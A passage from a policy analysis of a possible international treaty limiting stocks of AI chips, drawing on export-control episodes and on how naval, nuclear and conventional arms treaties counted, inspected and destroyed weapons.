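| $12 billion a year, analysts' estimate of H20 sales in 2024 | $2.4 billion | $2.2 billion |
| $17 billion a year, all Nvidia's sales to China in its last financial year | $3.4 billion | $1.2 billion |
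| $24 billion a year, if DeepSeek doubled the first figure | $4.8 billion | None |

Hoarding could thus explain anywhere from none to nearly half of the sales. Limited supply also held down deliveries, so the sales figures probably understate how much buyers wanted to hoard.

Sales after an export ban can't show whether buyers stockpiled chips beforehand. Economists usually treat a later drop below normal sales as a sign of early buying, but a ban stops sales to hoarders and everyone else. Unused chips in warehouses would be better evidence, and inspectors could look for them, but journalists rarely see them.

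### Guns and the green paradox

American gun sales are easier to measure because dealers run background checks on buyers. In December 2012, a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut, and President Obama called for tighter gun laws. The economists Phillip Levine and Robin McKnight, writing in *Science* in 2017, estimated that Americans bought about 3 million more guns than usual over the following months. Also in 2017, David Studdert and colleagues used California's records of individual sales to estimate that handgun purchases there were 53% above their normal level in the six weeks after Sandy Hook. The Senate rejected the main federal proposals in April 2013, so most of these buyers had rushed to avoid restrictions that never took effect.

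Even with such good records of gun purchases, buyers' motives are uncertain. Studdert and colleagues found another surge in purchases after the 2015 attack in San Bernardino, and it was largest in and around that city. This suggests that some people bought guns for protection rather than from fear of new laws.

The federal assault weapons ban of 1994 is a closer parallel, since it let owners keep the guns they already had. Jeffrey Roth and Christopher Koper found in a 1999 study for the US Justice Department that prices rose and manufacturers sped up production before the ban. Prices then fell back to their earlier level, partly because manufacturers had made so many guns.

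Economists call a similar effect among sellers the green paradox, a term coined by Hans-Werner Sinn. If governments announce a carbon tax that will rise steeply, the owner of an oil field expects later sales to be less profitable and so pumps more now. A policy meant to reduce emissions could therefore increase them for some years.

The effect is not inevitable. Corrado Di Maria, Ian Lange and Edwin van der Werf tested for it in a 2014 study of an American programme to reduce acid rain, which became law in 1990 and began to limit power plants in 1995. They found that coal prices fell between those dates, as the theory predicts, but found only weak evidence that plants burned more coal and no evidence that they switched to dirtier coal.

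Chip production would also be hard to speed up at short notice. CSIS writes that since 2022 Nvidia has had more willing customers than chips. When supply is that tight, a rush by one country mostly takes chips from other buyers and adds little to the world total. With several years' warning, manufacturers could build more factories, although some might hesitate to invest just before a limit. Despite the general shortage, Samsung had memory to sell to China because it had failed to win a place in the supply chain for Western AI chips.

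### Why early buying pays

If buyers expect a limit to make chips scarce, they expect the chips they already hold to become more valuable. Grandfathering lets them keep that gain. A cut in proportion to the baseline weakens the incentive to buy early but doesn't remove it.

Suppose two companies, A and B, each own 100,000 chips. Governments announce that in a year, every holder must scrap half the chips it owns at that point.

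| | A keeps | B keeps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither buys more | 50,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Only A buys 100,000 more | 100,000 | 50,000 | 150,000 |
| Both buy 100,000 more | 100,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 |

If only A buys, it ends up with as many chips as it started with, twice as many as B. B can foresee this, so it has a strong reason to buy too. If both buy, the treaty achieves no reduction, and each company has spent $3.1 billion (at $31,000 a chip) to have the same number of chips as before.

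Buying early makes commercial sense if

r × V > P

Hoarding chips before a limit is profitable if a chip's value under the limit, multiplied by the share of extra chips that the holder may keep, exceeds today's price. Under full grandfathering, the holder keeps every chip, so any rise in value is enough. If the holder must give up half of the extra chips, a $31,000 chip must be worth more than $62,000 under the limit. The 20% to 30% price rise that the Chinese dealer described would justify hoarding in the first case but not in the second. The real threshold is somewhat lower because the chips would also earn money before the limit began. A government that feared a rival might buy them even at a loss.

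### Ways to discourage a rush

Governments could base allowances on what each holder owned on a past date, so that later purchases would not count. This needs little secrecy, because the parties could announce when talks open that chips bought from then on will not raise anyone's allowance. But the rule would be unfair to a company that opened a data centre for ordinary reasons a week after the chosen date. The world's stock grows by about 8% a month, so a baseline six months old would leave 37% of existing chips without an allowance. After two years of talks, that share would be 85%. Owners would then press for a later date, and a buyer who expected them to succeed would hoard anyway. Inspectors would also have to rely on delivery records to establish what each holder owned on the baseline date.

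An immediate freeze on transfers works well if it comes as a surprise. The H20 rule came close to this and kept most of the ordered chips out of China, but it also left Nvidia with a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. A general freeze would leave half-built data centres empty and stop operators from replacing failed chips.

The main difficulty is keeping plans secret. CSIS compares the handling of the memory controls to a decision to attack "without the surprise". According to CyberScoop, a 2018 law meant BIS could issue its November 2026 rule without the usual public consultation. Even that plan leaked 11 weeks early. A treaty would involve at least the United States, China and the countries that make chips and chipmaking machines, and the US Senate would have to debate it.

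Short notice is less disruptive than a freeze because goods in transit can still arrive. However, four weeks seems to have been enough for Samsung to ship millions of stacks of memory. Short notice also leaves little time for consultation, which was one of the chip industry's complaints about the Diffusion Rule. The staged schedule that Scher and colleagues outline could instead give some owners too much notice.

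A ceiling that ignores the baseline makes r zero for any company already above the ceiling. Google, for example, would gain no allowance by buying another million chips before a limit of one million per company took effect. Companies below the ceiling would still hurry to reach it before prices rose. The burden would fall on the largest owners, so they would probably fight the treaty.

Limiting production first would cap the number of new chips available to hoard. A production limit is also easier to enforce quickly than a limit on holders, because few factories make advanced chips. It would have to cover dies, memory and machines as well as finished chips, as Huawei's stockpiles show. Governments would need a rule for dividing the restricted output among buyers. Announcing the limit could set off a burst of production, so it too would have to start at once.

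Combining a past baseline with an early production limit looks the most workable, since it depends least on secrecy. It would remove much of the reward for buying chips, but owners would still be tempted to put existing chips out of inspectors' reach, just as the Soviet Union moved tanks east of the Urals before a treaty limited conventional forces in Europe.

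## How arms treaties counted weapons, and what carries over to chips

A country can get around a limit by moving tanks or chips out of inspectors' reach. It can also stay within the limit by choosing weapons that count for less than they are worth. Negotiators have worked on this second problem since 1922, and several of their treaties used figures that both sides knew were wrong.

| Treaty | Central limits | What the count left out |
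|---|---|---|
| Washington, 1922 | 525,000 tons of battleships each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, 175,000 each for France and Italy | Fuel; the number of cruisers |
| SALT I, 1972 | 1,054 American and 1,618 Soviet missile silos; 710 and 950 submarine tubes | Warheads; bombers |
| SALT II, 1979 | 2,400 launchers and bombers each, then 2,250 | The total number of warheads |
| START I, 1991 | 1,600 missiles and bombers each; 6,000 warheads | Part of some bombers' loads; stored warheads |
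| New START, 2010 | 700 deployed missiles and bombers each; 1,550 warheads; 800 launchers and bombers including non-deployed ones | All but one weapon per bomber; stored warheads |

### Tonnage and the race in cruisers

The Washington Naval Treaty measured fleets by weight. It gave each country a total tonnage for capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and a separate total for aircraft carriers (Foreign Relations of the United States, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922). A new capital ship could weigh at most 35,000 tons and carry guns of at most 16 inches.

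A ship's treaty weight included the crew, ammunition and food but not the fuel or the spare water for the boilers, so it was lower than the ship's real weight at sea. This meant that a navy that had to cross the Pacific did not use up its allowance on fuel. Britain kept the *Hood* at 41,200 tons, far above the limit for new ships. Ships already finished kept the tonnage that their own country had recorded by its own method. Chip negotiators could similarly accept published specifications for old models and test only new ones.

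The treaty limited cruisers, destroyers and submarines to 10,000 tons each but did not limit their number, according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty*. This was its weak point, because the powers soon began a race in cruisers, many designed right up to the limits of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. A treaty signed in London in 1930 capped heavy cruisers at 15 for Britain, 18 for the United States and 12 for Japan, according to Naval Gazing (2019). Navies then built large light cruisers with smaller guns, such as the USS *Brooklyn*.

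Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with American export limits, much as navies designed cruisers to fit the 10,000-ton treaty limit. A stock limit that exempted chips below some threshold would probably lead to many more such designs, so it would also need to cap the total stock of exempt chips, or at least set a date for reviewing the threshold. The naval powers agreed to meet after eight years to consider technical changes, but eight years would be far too long for chips.

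The Washington treaty shows that states of unequal strength can agree to unequal ceilings. Japan asked for 70% of the American tonnage and accepted 60%. *The AI accord leaves weapons out* (Mahmood, 2026) claims that no two states of unequal strength have ever regulated a critical technology in a way that took away the leader's advantage or held back the other's development. The naval treaty did hold back Japan, though it isn't a strict counterexample because it had five parties rather than two. Unequal ceilings may not last, since Japan gave notice in 1934 and the treaty ended two years later.

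### Launchers, then warheads

SALT I, the first agreement to limit American and Soviet long-range nuclear missiles, counted launchers (silos and submarine tubes). Satellite photographs could show a silo but not how many warheads were on the missile inside. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* describes the deal as a freeze on silos and a cap on submarine tubes that let each side add tubes if it dismantled older launchers.

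By then the United States had learned to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), an American briefing paper, projected that this would raise the number of warheads on Minuteman missiles from about 1,100 to about 2,100 without new silos. It argued that freezing Soviet launchers would help protect the American lead in warheads. According to the encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties*, continued growth in warheads seriously undercut both SALT agreements. A limit on the number of chips would similarly leave each side free to use more powerful chips, and the side with better chips would have reason to favor the limit because it would help protect that side's lead.

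SALT II still counted launchers. The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* gives an overall ceiling of 2,400, due to fall to 2,250 in 1981. A lower ceiling of 1,320 applied mainly to missiles with multiple warheads. The United States never ratified the treaty, but Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* records that Presidents Carter and Reagan agreed to comply as long as the Soviet Union did.

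SALT II introduced a useful rule, reproduced in Law Insider's *Agreed Statement*, that counted launchers by type. If a country had tested one launcher with a multiple-warhead missile, every launcher of that type counted towards the lower ceiling, except those for tests and training. Neither side therefore had to prove what was in any particular silo.

START I extended this idea to warheads. The U.S. State Department's *START Treaty* assigns a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile. If the number for a type was ten, every deployed missile of that type counted as ten warheads, even if it carried six. A country could not deploy the missile with more than ten, so if it obeyed the rules, the count could overstate the warheads on its missiles but not understate them.

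Negotiators also had to stop either side from understating a new missile. A new type counted at the largest number of warheads its owner had tested it with, and a test release with no warhead aboard counted as a warhead. For most new types there was also a minimum:

minimum = 0.4 × throw-weight / weight of the lightest warhead tested, rounded down

Throw-weight is roughly the load a missile can deliver. A missile with a throw-weight of 2,000 kilograms and a lightest warhead of 150 kilograms would have counted as carrying at least five warheads (40 percent of 2,000 is 800, and 800 / 150 = 5.3), even if its owner had tested it with only three.

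A similar minimum would work well for chips that a manufacturer has deliberately slowed down. The H20 uses the same basic silicon as the H100 with much of its computing power disabled, and it counts as 0.15 of an H100 when measured by TPP. If every chip counted for at least 40% of what its silicon could do, the H20 would count as 0.4 of an H100. A limit of one million H100-equivalents would then allow 2.5 million H20s instead of 6.7 million.

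START I let the parties lower the number of warheads counted on some existing missiles, by up to 1,250 warheads in total. If they lowered it by more than two per missile, they had to destroy the platform that held the warheads and fit a smaller one. On the Minuteman III, they had to do this for any reduction. By the same logic, if an owner slows a chip with a software setting, the chip should still count in full, but it might count for less if the owner permanently cuts its links to other chips.

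### Why negotiators accepted wrong numbers

Assigning each missile an agreed number of warheads made limits easier to verify than counting the actual warheads. Countries could count launchers by satellite and multiply by the agreed number to get an upper limit on deployed warheads, without opening a missile. New START later replaced the agreed numbers with actual ones, so inspectors had to check the missiles themselves.

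For bombers, by contrast, the count was usually too low. START I counted each of the first 150 American bombers with long-range nuclear cruise missiles as ten warheads and each of the first 180 Soviet ones as eight. Bombers with only shorter-range weapons counted as one warhead. New START counted every nuclear bomber as one, although a bomber can carry 16 to 20 weapons. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that neither side normally kept nuclear weapons on its bombers, so inspectors would have found nothing to count, and the parties chose one as an arbitrary figure. Many strategists also worried less about bombers because they take hours to arrive and can turn back, which makes them poor weapons for a surprise attack.

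New Paradigms Forum's *The “New START” Agreement* objected that because of this rule the treaty might not reduce deployed warheads at all. The arithmetic supports this. A country with 60 bombers and 1,490 warheads on missiles would be exactly at the treaty's limit, yet it could load another 960 to 1,200 weapons onto the bombers. Its real total would then be about 2,450 or more, above the previous treaty's upper limit of 2,200.

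The bomber rule was tolerable because both countries knew it undercounted weapons and neither thought the other could gain much from that. Undercounting some class of chips would be safe only under similar conditions. Chips that can run trained models but are bad at training them might qualify for a low count if the limit is meant to prevent dangerous training runs, but not if it is meant to keep any one company from having too much computing power.

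### Data, labels and inspections

Each side must declare a total before the other can check it. When the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II in June 1979, the American delegation handed over a list of its weapons, reproduced in Federation of American Scientists (1979). It showed 1,054 land-based launchers, 656 submarine launchers and 573 heavy bombers, a total of 2,283, so the United States would have had to remove 33 to meet the 1981 ceiling. According to the treaty text from the Federation of American Scientists, the parties also agreed not to count 177 old American launchers that no longer worked and were partly dismantled. Chip owners will want dead chips left out too, but a processor is much easier to repair in secret than a missile silo.

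New START required far more detail. The parties kept a shared database of the number, type and location of their weapons, and each missile and bomber had a unique identifier. Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the factory at Votkinsk, and report its arrival, so that American satellites could follow it. Each side also had to exhibit every new type so that the other could examine its distinguishing features.

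Inspectors then checked the database against what they found. The U.S. State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012) gives the yearly quota as ten inspections of sites with deployed weapons and eight of sites with only non-deployed ones. At a missile or submarine base, the inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads. The host could cover the warheads to hide their design, as long as the inspectors could still count them.

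Chips already have serial numbers, and a register of them would be the natural equivalent of the New START database. The manufacturer would enter each chip when it left the factory, which is also when a new missile began to count under the treaty. Sellers and buyers would report each transfer, and manufacturers would have to show inspectors each new model and let them test it before the first sale. The *New START Treaty* kept identifiers and exact coordinates confidential but let the parties publish their totals. Companies would probably insist on something similar, since publishing the full register would reveal to competitors what chips they own and where.

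A label doesn't reliably identify a chip if somebody can move it to another one. Inspectors would need to read an identifier from inside the processor as well as the one printed on its case, and to be sure that the owner had not altered the software that reports the internal one.

Counting weapons under a treaty also depends on continued cooperation. Russia announced in February 2023 that it was suspending New START, and by March it had stopped sending notifications, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START*. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and took countermeasures, which the State Department described in *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023). In September 2025, President Putin offered to keep to the central limits for a year after the treaty ended. President Trump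 did not take up the offer, and New START expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that no negotiations on a successor are under way.

On 19 November 2026, Presidents Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limiting arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Trump said that when he asks China to stop building weapons, China asks whether the United States will give up 2,000 of its own. China could make the same demand about chips, where the American lead is also large.

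A lapse in data would damage a chip treaty more than a nuclear one. Missile forces change slowly, so American analysts could still learn a good deal from the last Russian figures. If the world's stock of chips keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, a register a year out of date would omit more than 60% of them.

### Chips in boxes, in transit and under repair

Arms treaties distinguish deployed weapons, which are ready to use, from non-deployed ones in storage, repair shops or factories. New START capped deployed missiles but not spare ones, which it allowed only at declared sites. It capped launchers instead, because a missile is of little use without one. The ceiling of 800 launchers and bombers, 100 above the ceiling for deployed missiles and bombers, was meant to stop either side from keeping a large reserve that it could quickly return to service.

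START I was stricter. The table shows how its rules might apply to chips.

| State of the chip | START I rule | Possible chip rule |
|---|---|---|
| Installed | A deployed missile counts at the number for its type | The chip counts in full, even if switched off |
| Boxed | A missile's launch canister counts as full from the day it leaves the factory | A sealed server counts as holding all its chips |
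| In transit | No trip may last more than 30 days | The sender's total includes the chip until the buyer confirms delivery, within 30 days |
| Under repair | A missile taken out of its launcher still counts until another replaces it | The chip counts until inspectors certify its destruction |
| Spare | At most two or four spare missiles of each type at a silo base | A small fixed allowance, beyond which spares count in full |

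Spare chips are more dangerous than spare missiles because they can be put to use faster. A missile needs a silo or a submarine, which takes years to build. Technicians can slot a chip into an existing server, or plug in a boxed server if the site has enough power and cooling. An allowance for spare chips could therefore be small. Cui and colleagues estimated that a large computing job needs about 5% extra capacity to cover failures. An allowance based on the gap between New START's ceilings of 700 deployed and 800 total launchers and bombers would be 14%.

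Whether a company complies can depend on the counting rule. Suppose a company makes the declaration below. The first rule counts every chip at a fixed value for its model, as START I did with missiles. The second, borrowed from New START, counts only installed chips, each at the speed inspectors find it set to. All values are in H100-equivalents.

| Declared chips | Number | Fixed value for every chip | Actual speed of installed chips |
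|---|---|---|---|
| H100s, installed | 300,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| B200s, installed but set to half speed | 100,000 | 230,000 | 115,000 |
| B200s, boxed in a warehouse | 100,000 | 230,000 | 0 |
| B200s, in transit | 20,000 | 46,000 | 0 |
| H100s, under repair | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| A100s, held as spares | 50,000 | 16,000 | 0 |
| Total | 580,000 | 832,000 | 415,000 |

With a limit of 500,000, the company would comply under the second rule but exceed the limit by two thirds under the first. The difference of 417,000 H100-equivalents could do 10^26 FLOP in about a week at 40% utilisation, once the company had installed the boxed chips and restored full speed. The second rule measures the company's present capacity more accurately, but the first is much better for a treaty meant to warn of a breakout.

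Counting every chip also has drawbacks. A company waiting for a new building would use up its limit on idle chips, and the owner of 10,000 dead processors would have to keep them safe until an inspector could watch them being destroyed. These are reasons for prompt inspections and a modest allowance for spares, but they don't justify exempting chips in storage.

### Millions of chips in private hands

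In March 2022, Russia declared 526 deployed missiles and bombers, and a total of 761 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. Google alone had AI chips equivalent to about 5 million H100s at the end of 2025. An inspector who spent one minute on each item would need about 13 hours to check Russia's 761 launchers and bombers, and more than eight working years to check a million chips.

New chips would also arrive much faster than new weapons did. The New START text lists thirteen existing types of missile and six of bomber, several of them decades old. Nvidia alone brings out new chips about once a year, and Google, Amazon, Huawei and others add their own. The body that assigned values would always have new chips to assess, and an argument over one chip could hold up billions of dollars of sales. While the parties to START I argued about a radically new design, it was provisionally counted as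 carrying the most warheads its owner had tested it with. A chip could likewise go on sale with its highest measured performance as its provisional value until the parties agreed on a final one.

The United States and Russia owned all the weapons that New START covered. The treaty forbade them to hand strategic arms to other countries or base them abroad, so it was clear which country's total each missile counted toward. Private companies, however, own most AI chips, resell them, and run data centres in other countries. A government could sign a treaty without knowing how many chips its companies held, and would have to pass laws to make those companies report.

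Inspecting data centres is more delicate than inspecting missiles because data centres have civilian users and may hold bank or hospital records. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describe a trade-off between the openness that proves compliance and the secrecy that states think they need for their security. They think five years of serious effort could make it possible to verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute. Counting chips is less intrusive because an inspector can read serial numbers without seeing any customer's data, much as New START inspectors counted warheads under covers.

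### Checking a sample

The huge number of chips has one advantage, which is that inspectors can rely on statistics. Suppose a company registers a million chips but has secretly moved 10,000 of them, or 1%, to another site. Inspectors pick serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. The number they must check is

n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

Here p is the share of false entries and c is the inspectors' target probability of finding at least one. If 1% of entries are false and the target is 95%, n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.99), or 299 chips. The sample would be almost the same size for a stock of ten million chips, because it depends on the share of false entries and hardly at all on the size of the stock.

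Small stocks are much harder to sample. If seven of 700 missiles carried extra warheads, inspectors would have to check about 243, more than a third of them, for the same 95% chance of finding at least one violation. Ten random checks a year, one for each New START inspection of deployed weapons, would have about a 10% chance. Those inspections could still deter cheating, since neither side knew which missile the other would choose and a single discovery would have been a scandal.

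The difficulty with chips is that 1% of a large stock is a lot of hardware. To notice 1,000 missing chips in a million with the same confidence, inspectors would have to check 2,995, which is still feasible. But the sample has to cover every site. If a company took all the missing chips from one of its 20 data centres and inspectors visited only three, they would have a 15% chance of visiting that one. Inspectors would also have to freeze transfers between sites during the check, or the company could move chips from one inspection to the next.

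Honest mistakes would make the result harder to interpret. If 0.5% of the entries in an honest company's register were out of date, a sample of 299 would have a 78% chance of containing at least one error. Inspectors could not treat every mismatch as cheating, though they might with missiles. They would need an agreed tolerance, a larger sample to tell a 0.5% error rate from a 1% rate, and time for the owner to explain.

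A sample drawn from the owner's register can't reveal chips that the owner never registered. Inspectors could instead sample from manufacturers' sales records and try to locate the sampled chips. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips made up about 3% of the world's computing power at the end of 2025, so a sample of 299 would include roughly ten of them. This method would work best for chips made outside the country under inspection.

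## How the CFE Treaty eliminated excess weapons, and what that means for chips

A holder that inspectors find to be above its limit has to get rid of the excess in a way that other countries can check. European armies did this with tens of thousands of weapons in the 1990s, under the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty). The members of NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact signed it in November 1990. It covered five categories of equipment between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains and gave both blocs the same ceilings. The limits below come from the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1993), and the holdings come from a history of US inspections on the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) website.

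| Category | Ceiling for each bloc | Ceiling for any one state | Warsaw Pact holdings, 1990 | NATO holdings, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 | 13,300 | 33,191 | 25,091 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 20,000 | 42,949 | 34,453 |
| Artillery | 20,000 | 13,700 | 26,953 | 20,620 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 5,150 | 8,372 | 5,939 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,500 | 1,701 | 1,736 |

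No single state could hold more than roughly a third of the two blocs' combined total, so the Soviet Union could not take its alliance's whole allowance.

Because the CFE Treaty set equal ceilings for both alliances, the Warsaw Pact had to cut far more weapons than NATO. According to an analysis from the time on the FAS site, the Warsaw Pact would destroy over 34,600 weapons, more than 30% of its arsenal, while NATO would destroy about 3,700, or 6%, excluding weapons from East Germany. Conservative Soviet leaders thought Gorbachev had conceded too much, but the military saw the treaty as a political necessity, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty*. An equal ceiling on chips would require similarly large cuts from the United States, which has less reason to accept them than the Soviet Union, which was already pulling its army out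 of Eastern Europe.

### How a state removed a tank from its count

The treaty called the removal of a weapon a reduction, and the procedure was the same everywhere:

1. Within 30 days of the treaty taking effect, each state announced how many items it would remove. The number had to cover the gap between its ceiling and its holdings, either at signature or when the treaty took effect, whichever were larger.
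2. It declared its reduction sites. It could use up to 20 at once, but only two during the first 120 days, while inspectors were checking the baseline.
3. At least 15 days before each round, it told the other parties the site, the equipment, the units that had held it and the method of destruction.
4. Inspectors recorded serial numbers or put their own marks on the tanks, and compared the numbers with the site's logbook. They might watch workers destroy one or two tanks before leaving.
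5. At the end of the round, which lasted 30 to 90 days, inspectors returned and matched the numbers on the severed parts against their list.

The host could not refuse these inspections, and there was no quota on them. Inspectors had the right to stay for the whole round, but according to the US history on the FAS site, that was impractical and unnecessarily expensive.

FAS's *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reduction of Conventional Armaments and Equipment* specifies where to cut a tank. Workers removed the turret, welded or cut the gun's breech, and severed the barrel within 100 millimetres of the breech. They also cut one of the pivots that hold the gun, took two pieces out of the ring the turret sits on, and cut away the parts of the hull around the final drives, which turn the tracks. After that, fitting a new gun or turret would not have restored the tank. A state could instead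 use explosives, squeeze the hull and turret until each was 20% narrower, or drop a wrecking ball until the hull cracked in three places and the turret in one. The state could keep any parts that the protocol did not list.

The protocol also allowed some alternatives to destruction, each with a quota. A state could convert tanks into bulldozers, cranes or fire engines, up to 5.7% of its ceiling, with a minimum allowance of 150 tanks and a maximum of 750. It could put up to 1% of its ceiling, or eight tanks if that was more, on static display after disabling the fuel tanks and either removing the engine or filling its compartment with concrete or resin. It could turn up to another 2.5% into practice targets. The quotas presumably kept states from relying on the methods that left tanks most intact.

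American teams recorded only four ambiguities in 110 reduction missions, according to the same history on the FAS site, and all four concerned how the host presented the equipment. In October 1992, Polish technicians presented 43 T-55 tanks as stacks of pieces. The inspectors could not tell whether the pieces came from 43 tanks or from a store of spare parts. The Poles said pieces were easier to transport and smash. The team recorded the components' serial numbers and watched for three days until all 43 tanks had been destroyed.

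On another mission, a NATO team went to Slovakia to confirm the destruction of 50 armoured vehicles and learned that Hungarian inspectors had already confirmed the destruction of 44 of them nine days earlier. The Slovaks had since scrapped the remains, so NATO had no definite proof. The United States and China would probably not accept a third country's word about shredded chips, so the shredded chips should stay on site until both have checked them.

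### Deadlines and totals

Each state had to complete 25% of its reductions within 16 months, 60% within 28 and all within 40, by November 1995. *The Implementation of Conventional Arms Control Agreements* (Wallner, 1997) reports that the parties had removed 47,424 items by that deadline, 95% of those due. These included 18,295 tanks. Later totals vary, probably because sources count voluntary cuts differently. The Arms Control Association gives over 52,000 items by 2008, the history on the FAS site gives over 58,000 by May 1996, and NATO (2006) gives about 60,000.

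Some of the weapons in these totals were not destroyed. Germany met a substantial part of its obligation by selling or giving weapons to NATO allies. Other countries lowered their obligations by declaring that weapons were awaiting export, which exempted them under the counting rules. Belarus stopped destroying tanks in February 1995, said it would rather sell them, and resumed only after Germany promised to help with the cost. Surplus AI chips would be far easier to sell than old tanks, so a treaty would have to ban sales to countries outside it.

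According to the FAS history, the treaty should not get credit for all the cuts. The Cold War had ended, Eastern European governments were short of money, and the United States had moved troops from Germany to the Gulf War. By contrast, most owners of AI chips want more of them. The CFE record is therefore good evidence that such a procedure can work, but weak evidence that chip owners would accept it.

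### Tanks beyond the Urals

The Soviet Union avoided much of the required destruction by moving equipment before it signed the treaty. In 1989 and 1990 it sent some 57,000 weapons east of the Urals, where the treaty would not apply, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Finishes Destroying Tanks*. The transfers were legal, and the Soviet foreign minister had described them in a letter to Washington a month before the signing. The declared Soviet total still shocked other delegations, and American officials found a discrepancy of 20,000 to 40,000 items. FAS's *The CFE Treaty*, a US Senate report, attributes the transfers partly to Soviet cuts and withdrawal agreements unrelated to the treaty and partly to a wish to avoid destroying the weapons.

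Moscow also reassigned equipment that stayed in Europe. It transferred three army divisions to the naval infantry, created coastal defence forces with 813 tanks, and argued that the treaty did not cover naval units. It classed 1,791 armoured vehicles of its rocket forces as internal security equipment.

Many governments, including that of the United States, suspended ratification until Moscow gave way in June 1991. The *Statement of the Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991) committed the Soviet government to destroying or converting 6,000 tanks, 1,500 armoured vehicles and 7,000 artillery pieces beyond the Urals by the end of 1995. The *Statement by the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991) committed it to capping the equipment of its naval infantry and coastal defence forces at existing levels.

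Foreign inspectors had no right to watch the destruction beyond the Urals, and it went slowly. The Jamestown Foundation reported that shortly before the deadline, Russia had destroyed 1,141 of the tanks and less than a third of the total, and said it could not afford to destroy the rest. The other parties gave it until 2000. They also agreed that, under certain conditions, leaving vehicles outdoors with their hatches and engine covers open would count as reduction. Russia finished with the tanks in June 2003, more than seven years after the original deadline.

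Chips are much easier to move than tanks. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so servers with 100,000 H100s weigh about 1,600 tonnes, which a large cargo aircraft could carry in about a dozen loads. A limit that covered only one region or only civilian owners would invite the same evasions. It would have to cover each owner's chips worldwide and include those of armed forces and intelligence agencies. Governments would be very reluctant to show their military and intelligence chips to inspectors.

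Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in December 2007 and stopped sending data and accepting inspections. NATO members had refused to ratify an updated treaty until Russian forces left Georgia and Moldova. Russia withdrew on 7 November 2023, and Sullivan (2023) announced in *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* that the United States would suspend its obligations a month later. Armies could not take back the tanks that had been cut up, as they could have if the tanks had only been locked in warehouses.

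### Missed deadlines and undeclared chemical weapons

Destroying chemical weapons took far longer than planned. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and gave its members ten years, with a possible extension to 2012. Russia finished in 2017. The United States had destroyed about 90% of its stock by 2012 but needed until July 2023 for the rest, partly because people living near two depots opposed incineration and the army had to use another method. That completed the destruction of the world's declared stocks, which had totalled about 72,000 tonnes. Shredding chips should be much quicker because it doesn't involve handling nerve gas, although local opposition could also delay a shredding plant.

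Syria's case is more relevant. It joined the convention in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes, which other countries then destroyed under the supervision of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The OPCW never accepted that the declaration was complete. In May 2026, well over a year after the Assad government fell, its inspectors found undeclared munitions, including rockets of the type that killed people in Ghouta in 2013, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). By September, the new authorities had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs by the OPCW's count, the first such destruction since 2014 (Al-Monitor, *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*, 2026). They also handed over around 100,000 documents on the old programme, according to the state news agency (Jeles, *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed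 regime’s chemical program*, 2026).

The destruction in 2014 eliminated only the chemical weapons Syria had declared, and inspectors found the rest only after a change of government. Inspectors who watched chips being shredded would likewise learn nothing about any chips the owner had not declared.

### Four ways to take chips out of use

The table ranks the options from the easiest to undo to the hardest. The times are rough guesses for a cluster of 100,000 chips.

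| Method | How an owner could undo it | Time needed | What inspectors would verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed storage | Break the seals and reinstall the servers | Weeks | Serial numbers on arrival, seals, cameras |
| Removal of parts | Recover the parts or obtain new ones | Weeks to months | Both the chips and the removed parts |
| Permanent disabling | Replace the chips, unless the disabling was faulty | Months or more | Speed before and after; the physical damage |
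| Shredding | Replace the chips | Months or more | Each chip's identity beforehand; the remains |

The CFE Treaty offers a model for sealed storage. The treaty allowed each bloc 20,000 tanks, with no more than 16,500 in active units. The rest had to stay at declared sites behind a fence at least 1.5 metres high with no more than three gates. Except for a few items under repair, a state had to give 42 days' notice before taking anything out and generally had to return it within another 42 days.

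Five million H100s in storage would fill 625,000 servers. Stacked four to a rack, the servers would occupy about 110,000 square metres, or a few large warehouses, not counting aisles. Running the chips again would take about five gigawatts, so inspectors should also look for data centres with unused power and cooling. Seals and cameras would show that somebody had taken the chips but would not stop a government from taking them.

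Removing parts is safer if a neutral country holds them, but the parties would have to choose a part that is hard to replace. The owner might quickly buy new power supplies or network cards from another supplier. High-bandwidth memory is scarcer, but manufacturers bond it into the same package as the processor, and removing it would probably ruin both. Inspectors would also have to check that owners don't hand over old spares and keep the working parts.

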